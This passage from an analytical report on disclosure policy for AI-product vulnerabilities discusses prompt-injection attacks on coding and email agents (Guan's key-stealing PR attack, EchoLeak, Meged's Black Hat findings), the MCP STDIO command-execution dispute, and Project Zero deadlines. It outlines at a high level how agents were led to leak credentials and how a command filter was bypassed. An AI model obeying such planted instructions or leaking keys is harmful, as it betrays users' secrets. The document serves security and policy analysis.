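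Guan first reported the attack to Anthropic through HackerOne in October 2025. It targeted Claude Code Security Review, which has Claude look for security holes in proposed code changes. Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal keys, and Guan demonstrated that it could. In November, Anthropic raised the attack's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 on CVSS, a standard scale that ends at 10, and paid him $100. It also blocked one command used in the attack and updated the security warnings in the product's documentation.

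Guan then worked with researchers at Johns Hopkins University to try the same idea on Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Google accepted the report it received and paid. GitHub closed the one it received, calling the behaviour a known issue that it could not reproduce. It reopened the report when Guan objected, and paid $500 in March 2026. Guan published on 15 April. None of the three companies had assigned a CVE or published an advisory, and none answered Lyons's questions.

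Google paid Guan's team a $1,337 bounty. Guan and Lyons both report that figure, but The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes the amount as undisclosed.

Anthropic and Guan agreed that the attack was real and critical, so the $100 bounty looks odd. Anthropic explained that the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", which may account for both the small payment and the missing CVE. If a product comes with no promise to resist injected instructions, an injection arguably breaks no security policy.

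An outside reviewer could easily have rejected this argument. Anthropic had asked for proof that keys could leak, rated the result critical and changed the code, which would be an odd response to intended behaviour. Users could also reasonably expect a tool that inspects strangers' code for security holes not to leak keys to those strangers. The documentation now warns that the tool "should only be used to review trusted PRs" (pull requests, GitHub's name for proposed changes), but Anthropic updated that part after Guan's report.

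There is a better case for not publishing an advisory. By default, GitHub withholds a project's keys from jobs that start when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of the project, so many projects were probably never exposed to that version of the attack. Anthropic also didn't have a complete fix. Guan himself pointed out that another command would reveal the same information as the one Anthropic had blocked, so an advisory would have drawn attackers to a weakness that was still partly open.

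Anthropic had already described the weakness in public documentation, where both attackers and customers could read it. The documentation advised having a maintainer approve outsiders' changes before the agent sees them. An advisory would have given the same advice to people who had installed the tool months earlier and had no reason to reread the documentation. Guan told Lyons that he knew some users were "pinned to a vulnerable version", meaning that they had set GitHub to keep running a particular release and would not receive later improvements. According to The Next Web, scanners will not flag the old release unless the flaw has a CVE.

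Copilot Agent runs on GitHub's own machines, so an advisory about it would mainly have given customers a reason to check old bug reports for hidden instructions and replace any keys that might have leaked. Neither Guan nor Lyons describes a real theft, though The Next Web writes as if attackers were already using such flaws, so these steps would probably have been precautions.

GitHub's handling, unlike the other two cases, also raised the question of whether the attack was real. GitHub had built a filter to keep keys away from the commands its agent runs. Guan took the filter's code from the published program and used it to show that GitHub had meant to prevent what he had done. A competent outsider could have made the same check without access to GitHub's servers. GitHub eventually made the check itself, because Guan had the skill to take the program apart and the patience to argue. In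 its second answer, GitHub only partly reversed its position. It called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring further restrictions.

### The command that Anthropic expected to run

The other April dispute concerned the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. In MCP's local mode, STDIO, an application starts a tool on the same machine by running a command from the application's settings. Anthropic's software development kits (SDKs), which other companies build into their products, pass the command to the operating system without checking it. Anyone who can get text into those settings can therefore run programs on the machine.

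OX Security, which sells software security products, found many applications that let outsiders do this. It contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes his own more restrictive tool. The rest of this account comes from OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*. OX repeatedly asked for a change to the protocol or the SDKs. Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected", and later raised no objection when OX said it would publish. Anthropic did change its security guidance to recommend caution with STDIO connections.

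Anthropic's exact reasoning is hard to know. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that "expected" is the only word Anthropic put on the record, and that the fuller explanations come from OX. One of these, reported in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, is that the attack needs the user's explicit permission to change a file. That makes sense for a coding tool in which the developer clicks to accept the agent's edits to the settings, but makes little sense for a web application that lets a visitor submit the command directly. OX also found one coding tool, Windsurf, in which the attack needed no click.

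Meanwhile, products built on MCP were receiving CVEs. OX lists ten affected products, nine with critical flaws and one with a high-severity flaw. Two of them share an identifier in OX's list, so there are nine distinct CVEs. OX marked only three products as patched when it published. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* gives a much higher count of "more than 10" patched vulnerabilities, but OX made over 30 disclosures and its list may not cover every repair.

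### A design choice or a root flaw?

The best defence of Anthropic comes from Hirschberg (2026), the chief technology officer of another security company. In *If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"*, he accepts that the CVEs are real and that the downstream products had bugs, but he objects to locating the flaw in MCP. Programmers' tools have run commands from settings files for years. Jupyter, a program that data scientists use to write and run code, starts its components from a file with almost the same structure as MCP's. Some development environments run a command as soon as a programmer opens a folder. MCP applications usually ask for approval first, so Hirschberg ranks them somewhere in the middle.

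Hirschberg's comparison with Git, the version-control program, is useful for triage. Git runs scripts from a particular folder, and nobody considers that a vulnerability. In 2024 someone found a way for a malicious project to place its own script in that folder while a user was copying the project, and that flaw received a CVE. The feature was the same, but a stranger's text had reached a place reserved for the owner's. On this view, the CVE system handled MCP correctly by giving identifiers to products that let strangers' text through and none to the protocol.

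The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's own rules take a similar position. Its *Security Policy* states that a local tool can already run any code because the user chose to run the tool, and that STDIO is "not a sandbox" (a sealed space that limits what a program can do). The project's *Security Best Practices* requires the application to show the user the exact command, warn that it is dangerous and wait for approval before connecting a new local tool through one-click setup.

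OX replies that too many developers will get this wrong. "Developers are not security engineers", its researchers wrote, and they should not each have to discover a danger in an SDK they trust. The ten products are decent evidence for this, and so is the application Flowise. Its makers filtered the commands, as Anthropic recommends, but OX got round the filter in a single step. OX also uploaded a harmless test version of a malicious tool to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it.

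The headline numbers are weaker evidence. The figure of 150 million downloads can include many downloads of the same package by automated systems. OX reports about 7,000 publicly reachable servers and estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable. OX also ran commands on six live commercial platforms.

The Flowise case also weakens OX's argument. Among other fixes, OX wanted Anthropic's SDKs to include a list of permitted commands. Flowise had such a list, but OX got around it by using a permitted program that normally fetches and runs other programs. A list in the SDKs might fail in the same way. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's strongest technical point is that cleaning up the commands would either break STDIO or move the attack down a layer.

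The objection does not rule out another of OX's proposals, which was for Anthropic to make developers switch on a clearly labelled "dangerous mode" before an application could build commands from changeable text. Applications with fixed commands would have worked as before. A developer who wanted to pass in text from a web form would first have had to write the warning into their own code. This would have broken some existing products, and careless developers would have switched the mode on anyway, but it would have warned developers who did not know about the danger.

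Nobody disputed that the commands ran, but there was disagreement over whether that made the protocol vulnerable, and two competent, unbiased reviewers could have answered differently. Several other organisations sided with Anthropic. LangChain told OX that application authors must check their own inputs, and the makers of FastMCP and Cursor also described the behaviour as part of the design. Flyingpenguin takes their agreement as a sign of poor thinking across the industry. It is also weak evidence that Anthropic's answer did not come only from self-interest, since each organisation was defending its own product too.

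An outside reviewer might have helped most by finding both that the protocol was working as designed and that the SDKs still had an unsafe default, and by recommending the opt-in switch. A CVE is a poor way to express that finding, because an identifier for the whole protocol would make scanners flag every product that contains the SDK, including those that never give untrusted users access to the settings. Security teams would soon learn to ignore the warnings. A fix to the SDKs could have reached users of the products that OX still marked as unpatched, once the makers of those products adopted the new version.

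The project's procedure does not provide for such a reviewer. The volunteers and employees who maintain an SDK assess reports about it, check whether the other SDKs have the same problem, and discuss any defect in the protocol itself with the specification's maintainers. GitHub assigns the CVEs, but only after the maintainers have accepted the report.

The protocol has since moved further towards Anthropic's position. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that its largest revision, published on 28 July 2026, shifts more of the security work from the protocol to developers. In August, Forkast's *The Model Context Protocol Reaches a Security Inflection Point* still described a fundamental disagreement about STDIO. Developers also keep repeating one another's mistakes elsewhere in MCP. Google, JPMorgan, the French government's digital agency,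 a software company and an Indonesian city each had to fix the same flaw in their own MCP servers, according to a researcher's account in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026). The flaw, which let attackers use a server to send requests on their behalf, was unrelated to STDIO, but it shows what can happen when security is left to developers.

### When the vendor did publish

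There was already a good precedent for disclosing flaws in AI agents, although The Next Web suggests that the silence over Guan's attack reflected the lack of any established way to do so. In early 2025 the security company Aim Security told Microsoft about EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that reads a company's mail and documents. An outsider could email an employee hidden instructions that made Copilot leak internal data, without the employee clicking on anything.

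Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw on its own servers. In June 2025 it published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, rated it critical at 9.3, and told customers they had nothing to install. The case closely resembles the hypothetical email agent with the poisoned invitation, and it shows that a prompt injection can receive a CVE.

Nobody publicly disputed any of the four triage decisions, so an outside reviewer would probably have changed little, except perhaps how many months the repair took. The record included a date and a description that customers' security teams could check against their own logs, but it did not show whether anyone had used the attack against them. Microsoft said that no customer had been affected, but outsiders could not verify this.

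The coding agents in Guan's research came up again at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 5 August 2026. Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex (Witts, 2026, *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*). He had tested the attacks on the vendors' own projects, with the default settings. In each case, an outsider could influence an agent through text or files that the agent trusted too readily. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) describes how the companies responded. Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* and PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* list the affected versions.

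| Product | Identifier | Affected versions | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | CVE-2026-54316 | 0.2.54 up to 2.1.163, which has the repair | Released several patches, then assigned the CVE |
| Gemini CLI | CVE-2026-12537 | Before 0.39.1 (before 0.1.22 for the GitHub add-on) | Rated the flaw 10.0 and changed what the agent trusts in automated jobs |
| Codex | None reported | None listed | Secured its own project and documented the risky file as untrusted |

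A team running version 2.1.150 of Claude Code can see from the first row that it has to update. Users of Claude Code Security Review had no such row in April, and their best clues were a change in the product's code and a paragraph in its documentation.

Even so, the Claude Code record gives users less information than the talk did. Its title describes a way to smuggle data out through a website that Claude Code trusted in advance. Underhill reports that the full attack also let an outsider run code and steal keys. A customer who read only the title might delay the update too long. An outside reviewer who had seen the whole demonstration could have asked for a fuller description.

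OpenAI's response looks much like Anthropic's the previous November. OpenAI protected its own project and warned everyone else through documentation, although the researchers cautioned that other organisations with similar workflows might still be exposed. It is debatable whether the flaw deserved a CVE, because it lay partly in how OpenAI had set up its own automated jobs, and a customer who had set theirs up differently might have nothing to fix. The open question was again who should be told, and an advisory would have helped customers who had copied OpenAI's setup.

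Anthropic and Google each issued one CVE for Meged's attacks but none for Guan's, although both researchers' attacks began with a stranger's text on GitHub. This is probably because Meged's findings contained familiar errors. Claude Code trusted too much of one website, and Gemini CLI could run commands from a project's file before its sandbox had started. An engineer can fix such errors and name the version that contains the fix. Guan's attack, however, relied on the agent reading text that it is meant to read. This explanation fits the survey by Piao and colleagues, in which vendors readily accepted flaws that resembled ordinary security breaches.

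The criticism in April may instead have embarrassed the companies into publishing more. Anthropic had also become a CNA eight days before the talk, which may have contributed. Two sets of cases are too few to separate these causes.

### The rejections that nobody publishes

These cases all became public because someone had a working attack and wanted to talk about it. A finder whose report was worthless has nothing to present at a conference, and a company gains little by announcing that it rejected a bad report. Wrong rejections therefore get press coverage much more often than correct ones. Even if AI companies were nearly always right, a reader who judged them by their published disputes would conclude that they are usually wrong.

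The bias can also hide mistakes. Suppose one company rejects ten valid reports in a year, and half of the finders publish. Another rejects 500 valid reports, but its confidentiality terms are so strict that only one finder in a hundred publishes. The public sees five mistaken rejections from each company, though the second made fifty times as many.

The sample is also skewed toward well-known companies. Anthropic features in three of the four cases here, which is poor evidence that it judges reports worse than its rivals do. Hirschberg suspects that OX built its campaign around MCP because Anthropic's name attracts attention, and that the same complaint about Jupyter would have gone unnoticed. OX also had a commercial interest, since the page that announces its findings also announces new features in its products to detect the problem. These incentives don't make the findings false, but they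 affect which findings people hear about.

Published cases are still good evidence that a particular mistake can happen, and of how it happens. GitHub's case is the most informative because readers don't have to choose between the finder's account and the company's. GitHub closed the report, saying it could not reproduce the attack, then looked at the same attack again and paid the finder for reporting it.

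## Do fixed deadlines work, and do they remove the need for triage?

Aonan Guan first reported his attack on Anthropic's code reviewer in October 2025 and published it the following April. A 90-day deadline would have made it public in January, whatever Anthropic thought of it. By itself, a fixed deadline only takes the decision about telling the public away from the vendor. Its supporters claim that it also makes vendors fix flaws sooner. Most of the evidence comes from Project Zero, a team Google set up in 2014 to look for serious flaws in widely used products, including Google's own.

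### How a deadline puts pressure on a vendor

In the earlier invented figures, acting on a report cost the company whose email agent obeyed the poisoned invitation $20,000, and wrongly rejecting a real one cost it $50,000, so it should act when the chance that the report is right exceeds 40%. Publication raises the second cost because customers learn that the company knew about the flaw on a certain date and didn't fix it, and some of them leave or sue. If this raises the company's own loss to $200,000, the threshold for acting falls to 10%.

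Publishing a mistaken report hurts the vendor much less than publishing a valid one, because customers who try the attack see it fail. As long as customers can try the attack, a deadline therefore harms a vendor that wrongly rejects a report but does relatively little harm to one that rejects a report correctly.

The date also has to be firm. A finder who is willing to bargain will usually give way each time the vendor asks for another month, because she doesn't want users' mail stolen either. Project Zero explains in its FAQ (2019, updated July 2025) that it puts the deadline in its first message to the vendor. Google's researchers had previously let vendors choose the date for more than a decade, and in that time many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed.

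According to the same FAQ, when a vendor called a report invalid or refused to fix the flaw, Project Zero published the details with the label "WontFix" and its own assessment of the vendor's answer. If the vendor was right that the bug was not a security problem, there was no reason to keep it secret. Under this rule, GitHub could still have dismissed Guan's report as a known issue, but it could not have expected him to stay quiet afterwards. Project Zero says the rule has significantly improved how vendors triage its reports, but gives no figures.

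### What the fix times show

In February 2015 Google reported that vendors had fixed 85% of 154 Project Zero bugs within 90 days. For the 73 bugs both filed and fixed since 1 October 2014, the share was 95%. Both percentages leave out unfixed bugs, which inflates the second one more. A bug filed after mid-November had been open for less than 90 days when Google did the count, so it was included only if its vendor had already fixed it within the deadline.

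The later figures include unfixed bugs. By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had sent 2,131 reports with a 90-day deadline and had published 95 of them before users had a patch, so it puts its success rate at 95.5%. That rate counts fixes made during a 14-day grace period, which Google introduced in 2015 for vendors that had already scheduled a patch. Of the 1,927 reports since then, vendors fixed 1,629 (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. The share fixed within 90 days was about the same as in the first count. Some vendors apparently worked to the extended deadline.

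Project Zero's best evidence of faster repair is that one vendor's response time for reports about the same product improved by 40% over seven years. Another vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates. Project Zero chose these examples, names neither company, and has no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline. It also concedes that some vendors have prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline. If engineers fixed a Project Zero bug a month sooner by delaying the fix for an unknown researcher's more serious bug by three months, users may have ended up less safe.

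Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) studied a broader sample in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They modelled how long vendors took to patch vulnerabilities from the early 2000s, drawing on records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, which ran Bugtraq. Once a flaw became public, a vendor that had not yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects released patches faster than closed-source vendors.

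Nobody assigned those publication dates at random, however. People may publish sooner when a flaw is easy to understand, and those flaws may also be easier to fix. The estimate also measures how vendors react after publication, whereas a deadline is meant to get the patch out before publication. It is still good evidence that vendors dislike having an unpatched flaw in public view, which is why a deadline puts pressure on them.

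Project Zero's public log of its reports provides more recent figures. Project Zero filed 46 reports in 2026 up to 5 August, and the 90-day deadline had passed for all of them when it updated the log on 3 November. Vendors had closed 15 of the 46 (33%) within 30 days, 21 (46%) within 60 and 37 (80%) within 90. They closed three more after 94 to 101 days. The other six were still open, and five of those concerned Android or Pixel phones, which are Google's own products. Closed reports include those that vendors refused to fix, so the share of flaws fixed may be lower.

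Vendors vary widely in how quickly they close reports. The FreeType project, which makes a font library, closed each of its four reports within four days, while the Linux kernel's developers took between 7 and 31 days. Samsung's mobile division closed five reports on the same day in October, although it had received them over two weeks in July and August. Samsung seems to have been following a release calendar, and a vendor with such a calendar could not meet a 30-day deadline just by having its engineers work more urgently.

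### How long should a deadline be?

In 2015, Google described its 90-day disclosure deadline as a "middle-of-the-road" choice. CERT/CC allowed 45 days at the time, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from finders and reports them to vendors, allowed 120.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) uses an economic model to study how long a disclosure deadline should be. A coordinator that wants to minimise harm to everyone first sets a protected period, during which it keeps the flaw secret. The vendor, which mostly cares about its own costs, then decides when to release a patch. Patching faster costs the vendor more, while delay leaves customers exposed. Because the vendor bears only part of its customers' losses, it typically patches later than would be best overall. The coordinator does best by shortening the protected period so that the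 vendor patches sooner. In some cases the vendor then releases its patch on the day secrecy ends.

Two extensions of the model are relevant to AI products. In the first, giving the vendor more time does not always produce a better patch. In the second, if some customers can protect themselves once they know about the flaw, the coordinator gains leverage and can shorten the period further. Customers of the email agent could protect themselves by stopping it from reading strangers' invitations.

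Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2010), in *Network Security*, examine a harm that disclosure can cause even when the patch is ready. An announcement protects only the customers who install the patch, and it helps attackers attack everyone else. A hosted AI service largely avoids this problem because the vendor can update every customer at once. The problem remains for coding agents that run on customers' machines, as Guan found with the users who had pinned their projects to an old release.

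None of this is enough to set the number of days in a deadline. The right number depends on how quickly attackers find flaws unaided, how many customers install patches and how much of the damage the vendor pays for, all of which are hard to measure for AI products. The models also assume that both sides already accept the flaw as real, so they cover only what happens after triage.

### Full X

On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich announced a simpler and stricter rule for Project Zero, called "Full X" (*Policy and Disclosure*, 2026). Project Zero publishes each vulnerability X days after reporting it, regardless of when or whether the vendor patches it. X is 90 for now and falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

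Under the previous "90+30" rule, which Willis (2021) introduced, a vendor that patched in time got another 30 days before the technical details were published, so that users could install the update. Project Zero had already tried "Full 90" in 2020, so only the shrinking deadline is new. The change also gives vendors more reason to patch early. Once the deadline X is 30 days, a vendor that patches on day 5 gives its users 25 days to update before publication, while one that patches on day 28 gives them two.

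Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows few exceptions to its deadline. Project Zero publishes after seven days if it finds attackers using the flaw, at once if somebody else has made the details public, and early if the vendor asks. It can also wait longer if publication would probably cause harm on a very large scale that a delay would help prevent. It has done this five times in 12 years. It waited longest for Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of processor flaws, which it kept private for 216 days.

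Silvanovich's reasons all stem from AI. Language models help attackers find flaws, so someone else is more likely to discover a flaw that Project Zero has just reported. They also help attackers work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs, so quickly that Project Zero now treats the time between patch and attack as roughly zero. Extra weeks of secrecy after a patch therefore protect users less than they seem to. The team also now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Negotiating over each one was becoming unmanageable, and Project Zero wanted a policy that it and vendors could automate.

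If the chance that somebody else finds the flaw is small and the same each day, the chance of rediscovery within a given number of days is 1 − exp(−rate × days). The rates below are illustrative because Project Zero's announcement does not give a measured rate.

| Chance of rediscovery per day | After 30 days | After 60 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 26% | 45% | 59% |

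At the lower rate, a vendor that takes 90 days instead of 30 adds less than six percentage points to the risk that somebody else finds the flaw before the vendor is done. At the higher rate, somebody else has probably found it by then.

A shorter deadline reduces this risk only if the vendor finishes the repair sooner. Otherwise, a 30-day deadline means that everyone learns of the flaw on day 30, before it is repaired. This example assumes that a vendor would normally take 90 days, that anyone who rediscovers the flaw is an attacker, and that attackers can use a published flaw immediately. If the flaw stays secret until the repair, attackers know about it for an average of t − (1 − exp(−rt))/r days, where t is the repair time in days and r is the daily rate of rediscovery. At 1% a day, the average is about 31 days for a 90-day repair and 4 days for a 30-day repair. If the finder publishes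 on day 30 and the vendor still takes until day 90, the average is 64 days. The shorter deadline therefore reduces the average time attackers know about the flaw if it leads to a repair by day 30 in more than 56% of cases. At a rediscovery rate of 0.1% a day, it must do so in more than 94% of cases.

In the 2026 log, vendors closed 33% of reports within 30 days, though they had no particular reason to aim for 30 days. The calculation exaggerates the danger of secrecy by counting everyone who rediscovers a vulnerability as an attacker. It also understates the value of publication, because it leaves out customers who use the published details to protect themselves. Still, it shows why it matters so much whether vendors can close reports faster.

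Vendors raised a similar worry when Project Zero consulted them. They feared that an immediate cut to the deadline would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. They also warned that a harsh deadline would push Project Zero's bugs ahead of worse ones from other finders, and that a vendor with no hope of meeting it might stop trying. Project Zero responded by shortening the deadline in steps. This addresses the concerns about exposure and about vendors giving up, but a deadline of any length can still push less harmful bugs ahead of worse ones if only some finders use it. If every finder adopted the same deadline, vendors could again rank flaws by harm, though they would face many more deadlines at once.

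Project Zero used to argue that publishing a few unfixed flaws hardly helped attackers, because its reports usually covered one link in a longer exploit chain and anyone who could build the rest could probably have found a flaw of their own. Faster AI-assisted exploitation weakens that argument, and it never fit AI agents well. Project Zero's FAQ says that opportunistic attackers prefer published flaws that need little extra work, such as design and logic errors. In the email-agent case, the text of the invitation is the whole attack, so an attacker only has to copy it.

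### Two verdicts that no longer move the date

Project Zero considered letting severity affect the deadline and decided against it. Silvanovich argues that severity changes how much a flaw harms users but not how likely attackers are to find it. This is a little too simple, because attackers presumably search hardest where the rewards are greatest. But another argument supports the same conclusion. If a flaw is twice as harmful, keeping it secret and publishing it both become roughly twice as dangerous, so severity doesn't help the finder choose between them. It does help in deciding which flaw to repair first, and Project Zero leaves that decision to the vendor.

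Leaving severity out of the deadline also removes one source of dispute. A shorter deadline for serious flaws would give finders another reason to exaggerate severity and vendors another reason to play it down.

Whether a bug is fixed also no longer affects the disclosure date. A timely fix used to earn the vendor 30 more days, and Project Zero and the vendor often exchanged several messages about a single bug before agreeing on whether it was fixed. The hardest cases involved code that the vendor does not ship to users and outsiders cannot inspect, which describes most of an AI platform. Vendors have also begun to protect users in ways other than patching, such as temporarily switching off the vulnerable part of a program.

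Before setting a publication date for Guan's attack under "90+30", he and Anthropic would have had to agree on whether blocking a single command was a fix. Under Full X, the date would have been the same either way, and he could have described the partial repair when he published. Project Zero still intends to track repairs and tell vendors when it thinks one is incomplete.

So Full X needs no agreed verdict on severity or repair. A calendar is enough to work out when a report becomes public.

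### What Anthropic and OpenAI do when they are the finders

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published three days after Project Zero's announcement, covers flaws that Anthropic reports to others. From 1 January 2027, the company aims to publish high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days and all others after 45, down from 90 days for both groups. It will usually release full technical details 30 days after a patch, down from 45, and will aim to take unanswered reports to an outside coordinator after 15 days. The seven-day limit for flaws under attack is unchanged. Anthropic says that it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, and that models can also help write the repairs.

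Anthropic's policy resembles Project Zero's but gives much more weight to the recipient's opinion. Anthropic may give a maintainer who is making progress another 14 days. It will agree on a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. When it disagrees with a maintainer about severity, it generally accepts the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer who lowers a flaw from high to medium gains 15 days. This deference is reasonable because many of the maintainers are volunteers who know their software far better than Anthropic does, but it allows the bargaining that Project Zero has just abolished.

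Anthropic has also found its deadlines hard to enforce. In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that remained unpublished after the 90-day limit, and another 168 due to reach it within 30 days. In November Anthropic acknowledged still holding overdue high- and critical-severity reports, and gave the maintainers of the affected software 30 more days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that those flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one.

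The hesitation is understandable. By 2 November maintainers had acknowledged most of Anthropic's reports but patched only about an eighth of the flaws. Many of the reports were recent, so that share is not a failure rate, but publishing the overdue ones would still have exposed users of unpatched software. But maintainers who see a finder let deadlines pass will expect it to happen again. Project Zero gets much of its leverage from having published 95 flaws without waiting for a patch.

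OpenAI sets no deadline for the flaws it finds in other people's software. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) calls this "open-ended by default" approach friendly to developers, and predicts that AI will uncover more complex bugs that take longer to resolve. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) usually requires the vendor's consent before publication, but OpenAI can publish without it if the vendor does not respond, seems unlikely to act, or strongly disagrees about the flaw's severity. This gives OpenAI wide discretion, but a vendor cannot tell from the policy how long it has before OpenAI might publish without its consent.

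In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a more detailed process for critical flaws in widely used software, based on its experience with PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of websites. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes five stages. First, maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the bug and test a repair. Selected organisations, such as hosting companies, then get early warning so they can prepare protections. Governments join the process next, followed by a wider circle of distributors and operators. After the patch is out, the same partners publish guidance and help people install it.

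OpenAI would choose the early recipients by how many people they protect, how long they need, and whether they can keep a secret, but the maintainers would make the final decision. OpenAI left the length of the disclosure window open and asked maintainers, researchers and operators for their views.

The PHP case supports arguments both for and against short deadlines. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that one of the two flaws dated back to an outside audit in 2024. Work on it stalled and restarted for months because PHP's security team could not agree on a repair and nobody knew of a way to use the flaw to run code on a server. A deadline would have forced a decision. In August 2026 the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical PHP flaw, and OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* adds that another company, Wiz, independently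 discovered both flaws, so rediscovery was a real danger.

The repair then took about two months, even with help from OpenAI, Cloudflare and others. A strict 30-day deadline would have exposed the flaws halfway through. Secrecy held until just before the end, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026), and many sites went offline as a precaution while they waited for the patches. Anthropic's allowance for software that is hard to update might have covered such a case, as might Project Zero's exception for harm on a very large scale. Under either policy, somebody has to judge that the flaw is bad enough to justify the delay.

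### The deadlines they accept for their own products

The same companies make different promises to people who find flaws in their products.

| Company | Flaws it finds in others' products | Flaws others find in its products |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Project Zero publishes after 90 days, falling to 30 by 2028 | Project Zero gives Google the same deadline as other vendors |
| Anthropic | Aims to publish after 30 or 45 days from January 2027 | No deadline; asks finders to wait for its written notice |
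| OpenAI | No fixed deadline | No fixed deadline; asks for silence while it works on a fix |

Google comes closest to accepting its own rule. In 2015 it said it expected others to hold it to the same standard, and Project Zero lists Google's overdue bugs alongside those of other vendors. OpenAI sets no firm date, either for bugs it reports or for bugs reported to it. A 2024 copy of its bounty rules gave a 90-day target for authorising publication, but its newer policy on CVEs doesn't include one.

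The gap is widest at Anthropic. Its argument that a flaw can no longer stay private for months applies equally to flaws in Claude Code, and it can fix its hosted services without waiting for anyone to install an update. Anthropic could fairly answer that a human has reviewed most of the reports it sends to others, often with a suggested patch, whereas the reports it receives are a mixture of good ones and nonsense. That is a good reason not to start a deadline as soon as a report is submitted, but a much weaker reason to have no deadline for a report that Anthropic has already confirmed, such as Guan's.

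Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced each report within about a week, naming the vendor, the product and the deadline but keeping the technical details private. Willis introduced this practice because a fix to a shared component doesn't protect users until the companies that build on the component pass the fix on. Such a notice could have alerted companies building on Anthropic's MCP kits while OX Security was still arguing with Anthropic about the kits. In its Responsible Disclosure Policy, Anthropic asks finders not to give such early notice without its agreement.

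### Who does the triage?

Full X does not require a negotiated verdict because Project Zero reaches its own before it contacts the vendor. It reports only vulnerabilities of substantial severity with a demonstrated effect on security, and it holds itself to high standards of reproducibility and clarity. Silvanovich writes that the policy assumes reports of this quality, and that vendors may reasonably treat poor reports differently. Anthropic makes a similar assumption, since its new deadlines do not cover AI-discovered findings that no human has reviewed. In both cases, skilled people employed or contracted by the finder have done the triage.

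Most people who report flaws in AI products have no such team. If a 90-day deadline had applied to every report in the first year of Google's AI bounty, finders could have published well over a hundred that Google had not acted on. Some of those might have been valid, and readers would have had to work out which, as they did on Bugtraq.

The vendor would still have to triage, because it needs to know what to repair before the deadline. A mistaken first assessment does more harm when the deadline is shorter. Suppose an analyst tries the invitation attack twice on day 5, sees nothing and closes the report. The finder sends a recording, and a colleague reproduces the attack on day 25. The engineers then have 65 days left under a 90-day deadline, but only five under a 30-day deadline.

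Project Zero's record is also a poor guide to disputes about what counts as a flaw. Project Zero rarely disagrees with vendors about severity, and the products in its 2026 log are mostly image decoders, operating systems and graphics drivers, with no AI models or agents. When a malicious picture corrupts a phone's memory, both sides can see that there is a flaw. OX Security and Anthropic did not agree that the default in the MCP kits was a flaw, and publication did not change that. Developers learned about the danger, but the unsafe default remained.

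If a finder publishes a report on a hosted agent after 90 days, readers may not be able to check even whether the attack worked, because they can test only the current version. A deadline guarantees that customers hear the finder's account, but to know whether to believe it, they would need someone else to have tested the agent as it was when the report came in.

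## What if the flaw cannot be fully fixed?

Suppose the company behind the email agent accepts a report that a poisoned invitation works 40% of the time. It rates the flaw as serious and assigns its best engineers to it. Three weeks later the invitation still works 4% of the time, and the engineers have run out of ideas. Embargoes and grace periods assume that a patch will eventually arrive, but this flaw may never be fully fixed, and the company and the finder may disagree about whether the work is done.

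### Why a model rarely gets a clean patch

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which reduces the impact but leaves the code in place. When an image decoder writes outside its memory, an engineer can add a check that stops the attack. But no single line of code makes the email agent follow instructions in invitations. Its model learned from examples which text to act on, and it receives invitations in the same stream of words as its owner's requests.

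The vendor can make the model obey fewer planted instructions by training it on more examples of them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains why such training never fully prevents jailbreaks. A model approximates the line between requests to refuse and requests to answer. Better data make the approximation more accurate, but no model generalises perfectly, so attackers can always look for a request that the model should refuse but answers.

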